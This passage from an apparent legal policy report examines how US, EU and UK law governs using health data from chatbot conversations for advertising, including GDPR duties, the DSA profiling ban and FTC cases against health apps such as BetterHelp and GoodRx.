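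| Law | Internal ad targeting | Disclosure to an ad platform | Sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA, hospital's chatbot | Usually needs authorisation | Needs authorisation | Needs authorisation |
| HIPAA, consumer chatbot | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| FTC Act | Illegal if deceptive; unfairness is hard to prove | Illegal if deceptive or unfair | Illegal if deceptive or unfair |
| Health Breach Notification Rule | Probably not a breach | A breach if unauthorised and the product is a personal health record | Same as for disclosure |
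| Washington | Needs consent | Needs separate consent | Needs signed authorisation |
| Nevada | Needs consent | Needs separate consent | Needs authorisation |
| Maryland | Apparently banned, even with consent | Apparently banned, even with consent | Banned |
| California, medical privacy | Needs authorisation if the company counts as a provider | Same | Same |
| California, consumer privacy | User can limit it | User can opt out | User can opt out |
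| Utah, mental health chatbots | Banned, except ads for the chatbot itself | Banned, with limited exceptions | Banned, with limited exceptions |
| Warren–Scanlon bill (not law) | Not covered | Banned without authorisation if the platform is a data broker | Banned without authorisation if the seller or buyer is a data broker |
| HIPRA (not law) | Would probably need authorisation | Would need authorisation | Would need authorisation |

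## European and British law on health data and advertising

Unlike HIPAA, the EU's GDPR applies to chatbot companies as much as to hospitals, and its restrictions on health data cover internal use as well as disclosure and sale.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT ads in 31 European countries (*ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*, 2026). Within days, the European lawmaker Sandro Gozi asked whether existing rules can stop ads targeted with sensitive information from AI conversations, according to MLex's *OpenAI ads’ use of sensitive information questioned by EU lawmaker Gozi* (2026). As written, the rules mostly can, but it is unsettled whether the strictest one applies to ChatGPT.

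### Five duties under the GDPR

Suppose that the woman with stiff fingers lives in France, and a chatbot company wants to use her conversation to choose later ads.

The company first needs a lawful basis for processing her data. Digiday's *OpenAI builds offerings on consent as it expands ChatGPT ads to Europe* recounts how Meta tried alternatives to consent. Meta argued that personalised ads were part of its contract with users, but regulators rejected this and fined it €390 million in January 2023. It then relied on "legitimate interests", which lets a company process data without consent if its interests outweigh the user's. Regulators rejected this too, after a ruling by the EU's top court that July. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) relies on consent for personalised ads from the start.

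Because the conversation contains health data, the company also needs one of the GDPR's exceptions for such data. Most cover situations such as medical treatment or public health, so in practice it needs *explicit* consent, which means the woman must clearly agree to the use of her health data for advertising. A switch labelled "personalise ads" might be enough for ads based on her holiday plans, but probably not for ads based on her arthritis. OpenAI's policy entry on personalised ads mentions past chats but doesn't specifically mention health data, so OpenAI would probably have to ask a more specific question or exclude health data from ad personalisation.

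If a user asks about her mother's dementia and the mother is identifiable, the user cannot consent on her mother's behalf. The company has no practical way to ask the mother, so it should not use such conversations for advertising, even if the user has agreed.

Purpose limitation also bars the company from reusing the woman's symptoms for an incompatible purpose. She typed them to get an answer to a medical question, and the company could hardly argue that selling supplements is compatible with that. Fresh consent solves this problem, provided the request makes clear that it covers old conversations.

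Data minimisation limits the company to data that is adequate, relevant and necessary for its purpose, even when the user has consented.

Finally, the company must carry out an impact assessment before it starts, because it would be processing health data on a large scale. The assessment has to describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks to users and the measures to address those risks. If a high risk remains, the company must consult the regulator before processing the data. It doesn't have to publish the assessment, so users rarely learn the results.

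Users can withdraw their consent at any time and have a separate, unconditional right to object to direct marketing. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Schrems v Meta and the age of old chats

*Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21) shows that data minimisation limits advertising even when the data isn't sensitive. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, received Facebook ads aimed at gay people although he had not put his sexual orientation on his profile. He had mentioned it at a public panel discussion in 2019.

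The EU Court of Justice ruled in October 2024 that a social network may not use all the personal data it obtains for targeted advertising without limiting the age of the data or distinguishing between types of data. Maximilian Schrems, who brought the case against Meta, had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. The court held that this remark did not entitle Meta to process other data about his orientation that it had gathered from outside apps and websites.

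A chatbot's advertising system would therefore need limits even if it processed only recipes and travel plans. The court set no specific time limit, leaving that to national courts. OpenAI keeps conversations until users delete them, and its policy entry on personalised ads sets no limit on how old the "past chats" it may use can be. If its advertising system did draw on years of conversations of every kind, that practice would be hard to reconcile with the ruling.

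The campaign network EDRi (2025) goes further than the court, arguing that most advertising based on profiling is incompatible with data minimisation and purpose limitation.

### Users who say no

Europeans who refuse personalised ads may still see what OpenAI calls generic ads. OpenAI chooses these using the current chat, the user's location, the time of day and the type of device, and relies on legitimate interests instead of consent as its legal basis. Legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions that allow the use of health data, so OpenAI can't rely on it to match an ad to a conversation about someone's illness, though doing so seems reasonable for a conversation about mattresses.

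OpenAI's placement rule avoids most of this problem by keeping ads away from sensitive health conversations. The rule probably still permits an ad beside a recipe request that mentions insulin in passing. In the earlier case between Meta and the German competition authority, the EU court said that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the prohibition applies even if only one item is sensitive. On that reading, using the recipe conversation to choose a saucepan ad could require explicit consent. OpenAI might persuade a regulator that its system ignores the word "insulin", but it would need evidence.

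Consent must also be freely given, which has led to a long dispute about "consent or pay". In 2023, Meta began asking Europeans to either accept personalised ads or pay a monthly fee. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, concluded in an April 2024 opinion that large platforms offering only those two choices will usually not obtain valid consent. It advised them to consider also offering a free option with less intrusive advertising, such as contextual ads.

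Under OpenAI's policy, users can choose personalised ads, generic ads, a free version without ads but with tighter limits, or a subscription without ads. Clara Westbrook, a privacy lawyer at Arbor Law, told Digiday that people could feel pressured to pay to avoid ads. This is a fair complaint about ads in general, since the free version without ads lacks tools such as image generation. But the EDPB was concerned about people paying to avoid tracking, and ChatGPT users can refuse personalisation without losing features. OpenAI's arrangement is therefore closer to what the EDPB asked for than Meta's original one was.

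### The ban that consent can't lift

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on services that carry or find other people's content. Article 26(3) bars online platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses special category data. In draft guidelines, EDPB (2025) explained how the ban fits with the GDPR. Pinsent Masons' *‘Rigid’ guidelines impact online platform advertising* reports the EDPB's view that the ban applies even if users give explicit consent. A platform that met all five GDPR duties would still break the law if it used the woman's inferred arthritis to show her a supplement ad.

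Platforms run by firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets are generally exempt. A small therapy app with a public forum might therefore not be covered by the ban, but it would still have to comply with the GDPR.

Enforcement has been slow. The journalist Julia Tar reported in March 2024 that the European Commission had asked LinkedIn how it complied. LinkedIn later stopped letting advertisers target Europeans by the groups they had joined. Agence Europe reported in *Nine civil society organisations urge European Commission to open a new investigation* that nine campaign groups had since complained about X, after the organisation AI Forensics found that brands and public institutions were apparently using sensitive data to target ads.

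### Whether ChatGPT is an online platform

Under the DSA, an online platform stores information for its users and, at their request, spreads it to the public. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) applied this definition to ChatGPT's features one at a time. Ordinary conversations don't meet it, because ChatGPT stores people's prompts but doesn't show them to the public. Conversations shared through a link don't meet it either, because strangers can't search for them inside ChatGPT. They argue that custom GPTs do meet it, because paying users can set up these versions of ChatGPT and publish them for any registered user to find.

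OpenAI could reasonably reply that the DSA makes an exception for public sharing that is only a minor part of another service, and that most ChatGPT users never open a custom GPT. Even if the custom GPTs form a platform, it isn't clear that the ban would cover ads in private conversations.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web to answer queries. OpenAI did not contest that description, according to Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put its search users in the EU at 159.1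 million, above the threshold of 45 million a month. They say it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately.

Whether ChatGPT is classed as an online platform or a search engine matters because Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act names only online platforms. Under that article, Facebook may not use Europeans' health data to choose their ads, even with their explicit consent. The ban doesn't currently clearly cover ads in ChatGPT, where explicit consent might be enough.

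The legal position of Meta AI is clearer, because Meta uses conversations with it to help choose ads on Facebook and Instagram, which are online platforms. The ban would apply if Meta used Europeans' health conversations this way, but the company left the EU out at launch, so the question did not arise then.

ChatGPT's designation still brings new duties by January 2027. OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks its service poses, including risks to users' physical and mental well-being. Vermeulen and Lemoine say that this assessment must cover its advertising system, and that OpenAI must publish a searchable archive of its ads. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU's move* treats whether the archive is required as an open question, but the relevant article of the DSA covers very large search engines as well as platforms. The archive must show who paid for each ad and the main targeting criteria, so outsiders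 could check which groups a seller of weight-loss products had targeted.

Approved researchers will also be able to request data from OpenAI to study such risks. They could use the data to test the health filter and perhaps to learn whether health memories affect later ads.

### Exploiting vulnerable people, and reusing medical records

The EU's AI Act deals more directly than any privacy law with a casino ad shown to a man who can't stop betting. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation and materially distort their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies even if the company didn't intend the distortion. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

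The EU AI Act's list of vulnerabilities that AI systems must not exploit doesn't include illness. Long-lasting depression may count as a disability, which is on the list, but a recent cancer diagnosis might not. The Act's preamble also says that common and lawful advertising practices aren't in themselves manipulative. An ad for vitamins would not break the law, but an advertising system that had learned to offer crash diets to people with eating disorders might well do so.

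Proving a case would be difficult. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, from the Brussels think tank EPC, points out that many harms from AI companions occur in private conversations and affect users unevenly. EPC wants a planned consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, to restrict advertising on AI products used for emotional or therapeutic purposes. Such a rule could apply more widely than Utah's if it depended on how people use a product rather than how it is presented.

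The European Health Data Space, a 2025 law, will let researchers, companies and public bodies apply for access to medical records for purposes such as research. Most of these rules apply from March 2029. The law bans anyone who obtains records this way from using them for advertising, marketing or setting someone's insurance terms.

This ban covers data that a company gets through the official access system, but not records that a patient downloads and uploads to a chatbot herself. She still has the GDPR's protection, unlike an American whose records HIPAA no longer covers.

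### The Doctissimo fine

The French case against Doctissimo concerned a website that offered articles, forums and quizzes on health and well-being and earned money from advertising. Like a health chatbot, it invited the public to answer questions about their health. Privacy International complained about it to the CNIL, the French privacy regulator, in June 2020.

In May 2023, the CNIL fined Doctissimo €380,000. Of this, €280,000 was for breaches of the GDPR:

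- It collected health data through quizzes without warning users or obtaining their explicit consent.
- It kept quiz data, and the data of people who had stopped using their accounts, for longer than it needed.
- It had no proper agreement with other companies that shared responsibility for the data, including for selling advertising space.
- It stored passwords insecurely, and until October 2019 it did not encrypt the connection to its site.

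The other €100,000 was for cookies. Doctissimo placed an advertising cookie on visitors' devices as soon as they arrived, and two even after they had clicked "refuse all".

The CNIL's most useful finding for chatbots is that answering the quizzes did not count as explicit consent, even though people chose to take them and knew what they were typing. By the same logic, a person who describes her symptoms to a chatbot hasn't explicitly agreed to any further use of them. The case is less informative about targeted advertising itself, because the CNIL did not base the fine on a finding that Doctissimo had sold people's answers. The case also took almost three years, and a large chatbot company could easily pay such a fine.

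Some chatbots may let third parties track users who have rejected cookies. Rijo (2026), in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, describes a study by the Spanish research institute IMDEA in which rejecting cookies left 80.8% of third-party services active. A chat's title alone can disclose an illness. Spain's regulator has asked for an EU-level review.

Fines against AI companies can also be overturned. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 for GDPR violations, but a Rome court annulled the decision in March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.

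### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the package is meant to save businesses €5 billion by 2029.

A leaked draft of the Commission's proposal would have limited special category data to information that *directly* reveals something sensitive. This was the most important change for inferred health data, because a label such as "possible arthritis", guessed from a question about stiff fingers, might have lost its protection. The published proposal kept the existing definition.

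It did include a new exception for AI. A company developing or running an AI system could process leftover health data if it had tried to avoid collecting any. It would have to remove any health data it found, or at least keep it out of the system's outputs if removal took disproportionate effort. This would help a company that trains a model on text containing stray medical details, but not one that wants health data to choose ads, since that company isn't trying to avoid it.

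The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information wouldn't count as personal for a company with no realistic means of identifying anyone. An advertising firm holding coded records of health-page visits might have benefited. The member states rejected this change when they agreed their position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they would keep the current definition and add standards for pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. They would also make AI training easier and change the cookie rules. The German news site netzpolitik.org criticised the position under the headline *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), or "more AI training, less data protection".

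None of this is law yet. The governments still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, whose members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Under the current drafts, a chatbot company would still need explicit consent to use health conversations for advertising.

### How British law differs

ChatGPT ads began appearing in the United Kingdom in June 2026, according to Digiday's *ChatGPT ads land in U.K. as OpenAI outlines EU privacy rules*, more than two months before they reached the EU. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, so the five duties apply there too. The main differences are in what surrounds them:

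| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Ads based on health profiling on a social network, with explicit consent | Banned | Allowed |
| A choice only between tracking and paying, on a large platform | Usually invalid | Can be valid |
| A guess about someone's illness | Health data even if wrong | Depends on how certain the guess is and whether the company acts on it |
| Company responsible for ChatGPT users' data | OpenAI Ireland | OpenAI's American company |
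| Personalised ads in ChatGPT | Not available at first | Not on OpenAI's list of exclusions |

The first difference exists because the DSA took effect after Britain left the EU, and the British Online Safety Act has no equivalent of Article 26(3). *Schrems v Meta* and *Lindenapotheke* also came too late to bind British courts, although judges may take them into account. The table gives the views of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British privacy regulator, on guesses about illness and on "consent or pay". The ICO accepts "consent or pay" if a company can show that people have a real choice, which depends partly on the size of the fee.

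British users have had some success with the right to object to direct marketing. Tanya O'Carroll, a campaigner, noticed in 2017 that Facebook was showing her ads about babies and motherhood before she had told people in her private life that she was pregnant. She sued Meta in 2022, arguing that targeted ads are direct marketing, which she had a right to refuse. The ICO supported her argument. Meta settled in March 2025 and agreed to stop targeting her with ads, so no court ruled on the point. If she was right, British chatbot users could stop personalised ads by objecting, whatever lawful basis the company relied on for using their data.

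OpenAI has been more cautious in Britain with its health features than with its ads. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it excluded the UK, the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and people could connect hospital records only in the United States. For now, British and other European users are so more likely to disclose health data in ordinary ChatGPT conversations than through a connected record. OpenAI generally bars healthcare ads outside the United States, so an ad based on that data would more likely come from a shop than from a clinic.

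## The FTC cases against health apps that shared data with advertisers

Between 2021 and 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with six health companies it had accused of breaking privacy promises: Flo Health, GoodRx, BetterHelp, Cerebral, Monument and Easy Healthcare, which makes the fertility app Premom. The FTC said each had sent information about its users to companies such as Facebook and Google without proper permission. No court tested the evidence before the settlements, so most of the facts come from the FTC's complaints.

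### Flo Health

Flo makes a period and fertility tracker that had more than 100 million users, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. According to the FTC's complaint, Flo promised "time and again" in its privacy policies not to share users' health details with anyone. But from 2016, Flo passed health information to Facebook's analytics tool, Google, Google's separate Fabric service, and two marketing and analytics firms, AppsFlyer and Flurry.

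Flo sent the data as "app events", which are reports that a tracker inside an app sends when a user does something. According to the FTC (2021), these events revealed facts such as a user's pregnancy, and Flo disclosed health data from millions of people. Flo had accepted each recipient's standard terms, which left the recipients free to use the data for advertising.

Flo replied that it had never sold data to Facebook and had used the same analytics tool as many other apps. Both statements may be true, because Flo could disclose the data without selling it. Flo paid no fine, but the order the FTC (2021) finalised that June requires it to get users' affirmative consent before sharing their health data and to have an independent reviewer check its privacy practices.

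### GoodRx

GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription medicines, was the first company the FTC accused of breaking the Health Breach Notification Rule. From at least October 2017 to March 2019, its privacy policy promised to "never provide advertisers … any information that reveals a personal health condition", according to The Markup's *The FTC Is Taking on Telehealth's Data Sharing Problem, Starting with GoodRx* (2023). Its telehealth site also displayed a seal falsely suggesting it complied with HIPAA.

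According to the law firm ZwillGen, GoodRx used Facebook's pixel, which sent Facebook the medicines and quantities people looked up coupons for, their health conditions and their IP addresses. Some of this leaked through web addresses that contained the medicine's name. GoodRx allegedly also set some pixels to send names, email addresses, phone numbers and dates of birth.

In August 2019, GoodRx uploaded lists of customers to Facebook with their email addresses, phone numbers and the names of medicines they had bought, then showed those customers health-related ads. It named some of its Facebook audiences "HIV" and "Hepatitis C", which linked the people on those lists to a disease.

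The FTC argued that GoodRx had deceived its users, and that using and disclosing their health data for advertising without consent was unfair. It also treated the unauthorised disclosures to Facebook, Google, Criteo, Branch and Twilio as breaches under the Health Breach Notification Rule, and said GoodRx should have notified its users, the agency and the media. Commissioner Christine Wilson had dissented in 2021 when the FTC issued a statement on how the rule applied to health apps, but she agreed that GoodRx had broken the rule on a plain reading of its text.

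GoodRx paid a $1.5 million penalty and may no longer share users' health data with other companies for advertising. More than 55 million people had visited or used GoodRx's site or apps since January 2017, according to Compliance Chief 360's *GoodRx Gets First FTC Action for Health Breach Notification Rule Violations*, though this figure doesn't show how many people's health data GoodRx disclosed.

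GoodRx responded that it had fixed the problem in 2020, before the FTC's inquiry began, and that the settlement would require no significant changes. MediaPost's *GoodRx And Tech Platforms Sued Over Privacy* reports that Criteo disputed its part in the case, saying it had never received names, email addresses or prescription details, only reports of whether someone had clicked a coupon.

### What Facebook learned about one BetterHelp user

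BetterHelp matches people with therapists online for $60 to $90 a week. The woman in this example is imaginary, but the practices and dates come from the FTC's complaint.

In September 2017, a woman filled in BetterHelp's intake questionnaire, which included questions about depression, suicidal thoughts and problems with intimacy. At the question about medication, she read that her answers "will stay private between you and your counselor". She then created an account with her email address and started paying for therapy.

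The next month, BetterHelp uploads the email addresses of all its current and former users, nearly 2 million people, to Facebook. It wants to show them ads asking them to recommend BetterHelp to their Facebook friends. BetterHelp hashes the addresses first, so hers becomes a meaningless string of characters. The list contains no diagnosis and none of her answers, but Facebook can still work out that she has sought therapy:

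| What Facebook has | What Facebook can conclude |
|---|---|
| A list of hashes from BetterHelp | These people gave BetterHelp their email addresses |
| The same hash, made from the address on her Facebook account | She is one of them |
| Knowledge of what BetterHelp sells | She has sought therapy |

A BetterHelp user's email address counts as health data because people gave the company their addresses only when they took steps to sign up for therapy. Being on the company's list therefore reveals an interest in therapy, whereas being on a bookshop's list would reveal nothing about the user's health. Facebook could occasionally be wrong to conclude that someone was interested in therapy, for instance if they had signed up out of curiosity, and it couldn't tell from the list alone what their problem was.

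BetterHelp hashed the email addresses only to protect them if a hacker stole the list. Under its terms, Facebook would match hashed addresses to accounts, and the advertising depended on this matching. In 2017 and 2018, BetterHelp uploaded more than 7 million addresses, and Facebook matched more than 4 million of them to its users. In a 2024 blog post, the FTC warned companies not to claim that hashing makes personal information anonymous.

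Suppose the woman stops therapy and returns in December 2018. The questionnaire now includes a question about previous therapy, and she answers yes. BetterHelp's pixel sends this answer to Facebook as an event named "AddToWishlist", along with an identifier such as her IP address. In July of that year, a junior marketing analyst at BetterHelp had told the Facebook employee who handled its account what the event meant. Between November 2018 and March 2020, BetterHelp disclosed the previous therapy of more than 1.5 million people this way.

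BetterHelp used this information to show ads to people who had visited its site and to have Facebook look for similar people who might sign up. The FTC says that search brought in tens of thousands of paying users. In January 2019, BetterHelp also gave Snapchat the email and IP addresses of about 5.6 million visitors, possibly including the woman's.

In February 2020, a BetterHelp user read in the news that the company shared data with Facebook, and she complained. Customer service replied from a script that her health information was "protected and not exposed" to Facebook. BetterHelp didn't state in its privacy policy that it might use and disclose health information for advertising until that September, three years after she signed up.

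### The order against BetterHelp

BetterHelp let a junior analyst decide which users' health information to upload to Facebook. The analyst was a recent graduate who had never worked in marketing and had little training in protecting health data. Until at least January 2021, nobody on the marketing team had to read the company's privacy policy.

The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* lists eight charges against BetterHelp. Two allege that the company unfairly failed to protect health data and unfairly collected, used and disclosed it without affirmative express consent. Five concern misleading statements or omissions about how it used and disclosed the data, and the last concerns a false HIPAA seal. The FTC argued that the disclosures were likely to cause stigma and distress, and that customers had paid more for the service because they believed it was private.

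The FTC finalised its order against BetterHelp in July 2023. BetterHelp may not share health data with other companies for advertising, except with service providers and a few others. It also may not share any personal data to show ads to past visitors. It needs express consent before sharing personal data for other purposes. An outside assessor must check its privacy programme every two years for 20 years.

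The order also requires BetterHelp to ask the companies that received data without users' consent to delete it. BetterHelp had already deleted some of the data from the platforms' advertising tools, but this did not remove it from their underlying databases. Facebook had used the data for its own purposes, including research and improving its advertising products. The order binds only BetterHelp, so it doesn't force Facebook to comply with a deletion request.

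BetterHelp described the data as "limited, encrypted information", which is misleading because Facebook could match the hashed email addresses to its users. BetterHelp also called its advertising "industry-standard practice", which is partly fair, since other health companies used the same tools.

BetterHelp paid $7.8 million for refunds to people who paid for its services between August 2017 and December 2020. About 800,000 people were eligible for just under $10 each, according to ABC News' *BetterHelp customers begin receiving refund notices from $7.8M data privacy settlement*. The FTC later announced a second round of more than $2.6 million for over 534,000 people who accepted the first payment. The woman in the example could have received about $15 in total, at most a quarter of the price of one week's therapy. People who filled in the questionnaire but never paid weren't eligible, although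 BetterHelp had sent many of their addresses to Facebook and Snapchat too.

### Premom, Cerebral and Monument

Premom is an app for tracking ovulation. The FTC alleged that from 2018 Premom shared identifiable health information with Google and AppsFlyer, breaking its promises to users and violating the Health Breach Notification Rule. The FTC also alleged that Premom sent sensitive data to two foreign analytics companies, Jiguang and Umeng, until 2020.

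The apps shared the data through software development kits, ready-made packages of code that developers add to their apps. According to the FTC, the data included precise locations and device identifiers that users couldn't change without buying a new phone. Someone who deleted the app and opened new accounts elsewhere would still be recognisable from such an identifier.

Easy Healthcare paid a $100,000 penalty to settle the FTC's case over Premom in 2023, and another $100,000 in total to Connecticut, Oregon and the District of Columbia. In a statement on Premom's website, quoted by CBS News, the company said that settling was not an admission of wrongdoing and that it does not sell health information or share it for advertising.

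Healthcare Dive reports that Cerebral, a mental health company, gave data on nearly 3.2 million people to companies such as LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok through trackers on its website and apps. The data included medical and prescription histories as well as pharmacy and insurance details. The FTC also accused Cerebral of careless security, such as failing to stop former employees from opening patient records.

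The 2024 order required Cerebral to pay nearly $5.1 million in refunds and a $10 million penalty, but MedCity News reports that the FTC would suspend all but $2 million of the penalty because the company couldn't afford the rest. The FTC sent customers the refunds because Cerebral had kept charging them after they asked to cancel, not because of the loss of privacy. The order also bans Cerebral from using people's data for most marketing.

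Monument treats alcohol addiction online and promised a "100% confidential" service, according to the FTC's complaint. HIPAA Journal reports that Monument sent advertising platforms customers' email and IP addresses along with their actions, which it labeled with plain English names such as "Paid: Weekly Therapy". The FTC says Monument disclosed information about as many as 84,000 people but couldn't give an exact number because it hadn't adequately tracked what it collected and sent.

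The FTC accused Monument of violating the FTC Act and a 2018 law against deception in addiction treatment. In 2024, Monument agreed to stop disclosing health data for advertising. According to McKeon's *FTC bans Monument from disclosing health data to third-party advertisers*, it also faced a $2.5 million civil penalty, but the order suspended payment because the company couldn't afford it.

### Hims & Hers and the FTC's current position

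The FTC has continued to bring such cases under the Trump administration. On 29 July 2026, it joined Utah and California in suing the telehealth company Hims & Hers over its privacy and billing practices. According to Hooper Lundy's *Digital Health Blog* (2026), the complaint alleges that the company shared information about customers' medical conditions with platforms including Meta and Snap by uploading customer lists and using pixels. GoodRx and BetterHelp had used the same two methods.

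Hims & Hers called the claims "baseless" (Hughes, 2026, *FTC sues Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations, deceptive billing practices*). Venable's *FTC and States Take Action Against Hims & Hers* (2026) calls the lawsuit an important test case because, if the company doesn't settle, a judge may have to rule on legal theories that earlier companies chose not to contest. On 10 November, the FTC (2026) announced that five more states had joined the lawsuit: Arizona, Florida, Nebraska, Ohio and Wisconsin. The case therefore has support from both Republican and Democratic officials.

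In September 2026, the FTC withdrew its 2021 policy statement on health apps. Its *Rescission of Policy Statement* explains that the statement had brought "minimal benefit" and that later rulemaking had superseded it. The Health Breach Notification Rule remains in force, including its 2024 amendments.

None of these cases involves an AI chatbot, and the FTC's 2025 orders to chatbot companies only asked for information.

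### Strong promises and standard tools

The companies typically made strong privacy promises, installed a standard marketing tool and then didn't check what it sent. A pixel that reports page addresses and purchases does little harm on a shoe shop's website, where it might reveal that someone wants boots. On a site that sells medicines or therapy, the same pixel can reveal an illness. A company can disclose this information without deciding to, simply by installing the tool with its default settings.

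BetterHelp's lack of control over data sharing is the best documented, but Monument also kept no proper data inventory, and Flo and Premom accepted their recipients' terms without limiting what the recipients could do with the data. In companies like these, one team can write a privacy promise while another installs code that breaks it, without either noticing.

Not all of this conduct was careless. Somebody at GoodRx chose to name an audience "HIV", and BetterHelp gave its staff false replies to send to worried customers. BetterHelp also profited directly from the data, because it helped the company find people likely to want therapy.

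### Penalties compared with revenue

| Company | What it paid | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Flo | Nothing | None |
| GoodRx | $1.5 million | Civil penalty |
| BetterHelp | $7.8 million | Refunds to paying customers |
| Premom | $200,000 | Federal and state settlements |
| Cerebral | About $7.1 million | Refunds over cancellations, and $2 million of a $10 million penalty |
| Monument | Nothing | $2.5 million penalty suspended |

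These amounts were small for the larger companies. BetterHelp had revenue of more than $345 million in 2020 and $720 million in 2021, so its payment was about 2.3% of its 2020 revenue, or roughly four days of its 2021 revenue. It spent $10 million to $20 million on Facebook ads in 2020 alone. GoodRx had revenue of roughly $750 million a year when it settled, so its penalty was less than one day's revenue.

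BetterHelp may have gained more from using health information for advertising than it paid in the settlement. The FTC says the practice brought in hundreds of thousands of new users. If that means at least 200,000 people, and each paid $60 for one week, they generated at least $12 million in revenue. BetterHelp's profit was smaller because it had to pay therapists and advertising platforms, but many customers presumably stayed longer than a week.

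The restrictions in the FTC's orders may matter more than the payments. If BetterHelp violates its order, it could face penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, according to the FTC. BetterHelp has millions of users, so repeating the same conduct could be very expensive. Smaller companies are harder to deter with fines because they may be unable to pay, as Cerebral and Monument show.

### Whether health apps changed their practices

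Some of the accused companies changed their practices before they settled. BetterHelp curtailed its use of health data for advertising in December 2020, after press reports and the start of the FTC's investigation but more than two years before the settlement. In October 2021, it removed its assurance that health information would stay between the user and her counsellor, and began letting visitors opt out of disclosures for advertising. Its revenue still more than doubled in 2021, so the change in data use evidently didn't cripple the business, although customers gained earlier contributed to that revenue.

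There is much less evidence about the rest of the industry. No one appears to have published an audit comparing the same health apps before and after these cases. The allegations against Hims & Hers suggest that at least one large company wasn't deterred, but they remain unproven.

A good audit would record the data that a fixed set of apps sends from users' phones and repeat the test each year. It would still miss customer lists that companies upload from their own computers, as well as data sent directly between servers. If pixels disappeared from health apps, the companies might have stopped sharing data or switched to a method outsiders can't see.

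The independent assessments that the FTC requires could cover these hidden methods, but only at companies with an order against them. The FTC's summary of the BetterHelp order doesn't mention any duty to publish the results.

### How far the cases apply to chatbots

A customer list reveals more about the people on it when the product is more specialised. A therapy chatbot that uploaded its customers' email addresses to Facebook would repeat the BetterHelp case almost exactly, because everyone on the list would have sought help with their mental health. The hashed email addresses that OpenAI gives its marketing partners, by contrast, reveal only that someone uses ChatGPT.

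When OpenAI sells ads, it is in Facebook's position, and a health company that advertises in ChatGPT might send it the kind of data that BetterHelp sent Facebook. The six FTC cases were against the health companies, not the platforms that received the data. OpenAI bans such data, but the ban would be hard to enforce. An event name like "AddToWishlist" looks innocent, and OpenAI would have to know which answer had triggered it to recognize the data as health information.

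The cases apply least clearly to a chatbot company that doesn't share health conversations but uses them to choose ads on its own service. But the FTC charged BetterHelp with *using* health information for advertising without consent, as well as with disclosing it. WilmerHale's *FTC brings first of its kind enforcement action against GoodRx* (2023) suggests that the agency may regard any use of health data for advertising without affirmative express consent as potentially illegal, even if the privacy policy discloses it. That view could cover a chatbot with its own advertising system.

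However, GoodRx and BetterHelp both advertised through other companies, and no court has ruled on whether the theory extends to purely internal use. The main advertising ban in BetterHelp's order covers only data sharing. The FTC's argument about injury would also be weaker against a free chatbot that used data only internally, because its users haven't paid extra for privacy and the stigma the FTC described came from disclosure to others.

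In-house advertising is also harder to uncover. Press reports preceded the FTC's cases against Flo and BetterHelp, and researchers can often detect trackers because they send data from a user's own device to another company. A chatbot company, however, can analyze a conversation and choose an ad entirely on its own servers. Outsiders would have to rely on whistleblowers, regulators who can demand internal records, or tests that compare the ads shown to accounts with different health histories.

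## Lawsuits over trackers on health apps and websites

The FTC's 2021 order made Flo Health change its practices, but it gave users no money and did not apply to the companies that had received their data. Users sued both Flo and those companies. On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in San Francisco found that Meta had broken California's eavesdropping law by recording what women told the period-tracking app. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Illegally Recorded Women's Menstrual Data, Jury Finds (2)* (2025) calls this the first major privacy verdict against a Big Tech company.

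The California Invasion of Privacy Act dates from the 1960s. Section 632 forbids intentionally using an electronic device to eavesdrop on or record a confidential communication without the consent of everyone taking part. It applies to whoever does the recording, so a company can be liable to people it has never dealt with. A victim can claim $5,000 per violation without proving loss, whereas Washington's health data law requires proof of injury to business or property.

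### What Flo's app sent to Meta

The case covers people who used Flo between November 2016 and February 2019, when every new user had to complete a short survey. Serge Egelman, a Berkeley computer scientist who testified for the users, tested old versions of the app. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions* (2025), he found that when a user tapped "Next", Flo's code logged the question and her answer. It then called code from Meta's software development kit (SDK), which was built into the app. Meta's code recorded the question and answer and sent them to Meta, all within microseconds.

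| What the user did | What Meta received |
|---|---|
| Said she wanted to get pregnant | "GOAL:GET_PREGNANT" |
| Gave the start date of her last period | "known", without the date |
| Gave her year of birth | Her age and an age range |
| Opened the calendar after the survey | The day of her cycle, such as 16, with a label such as "ordinary" or "pregnancy" |

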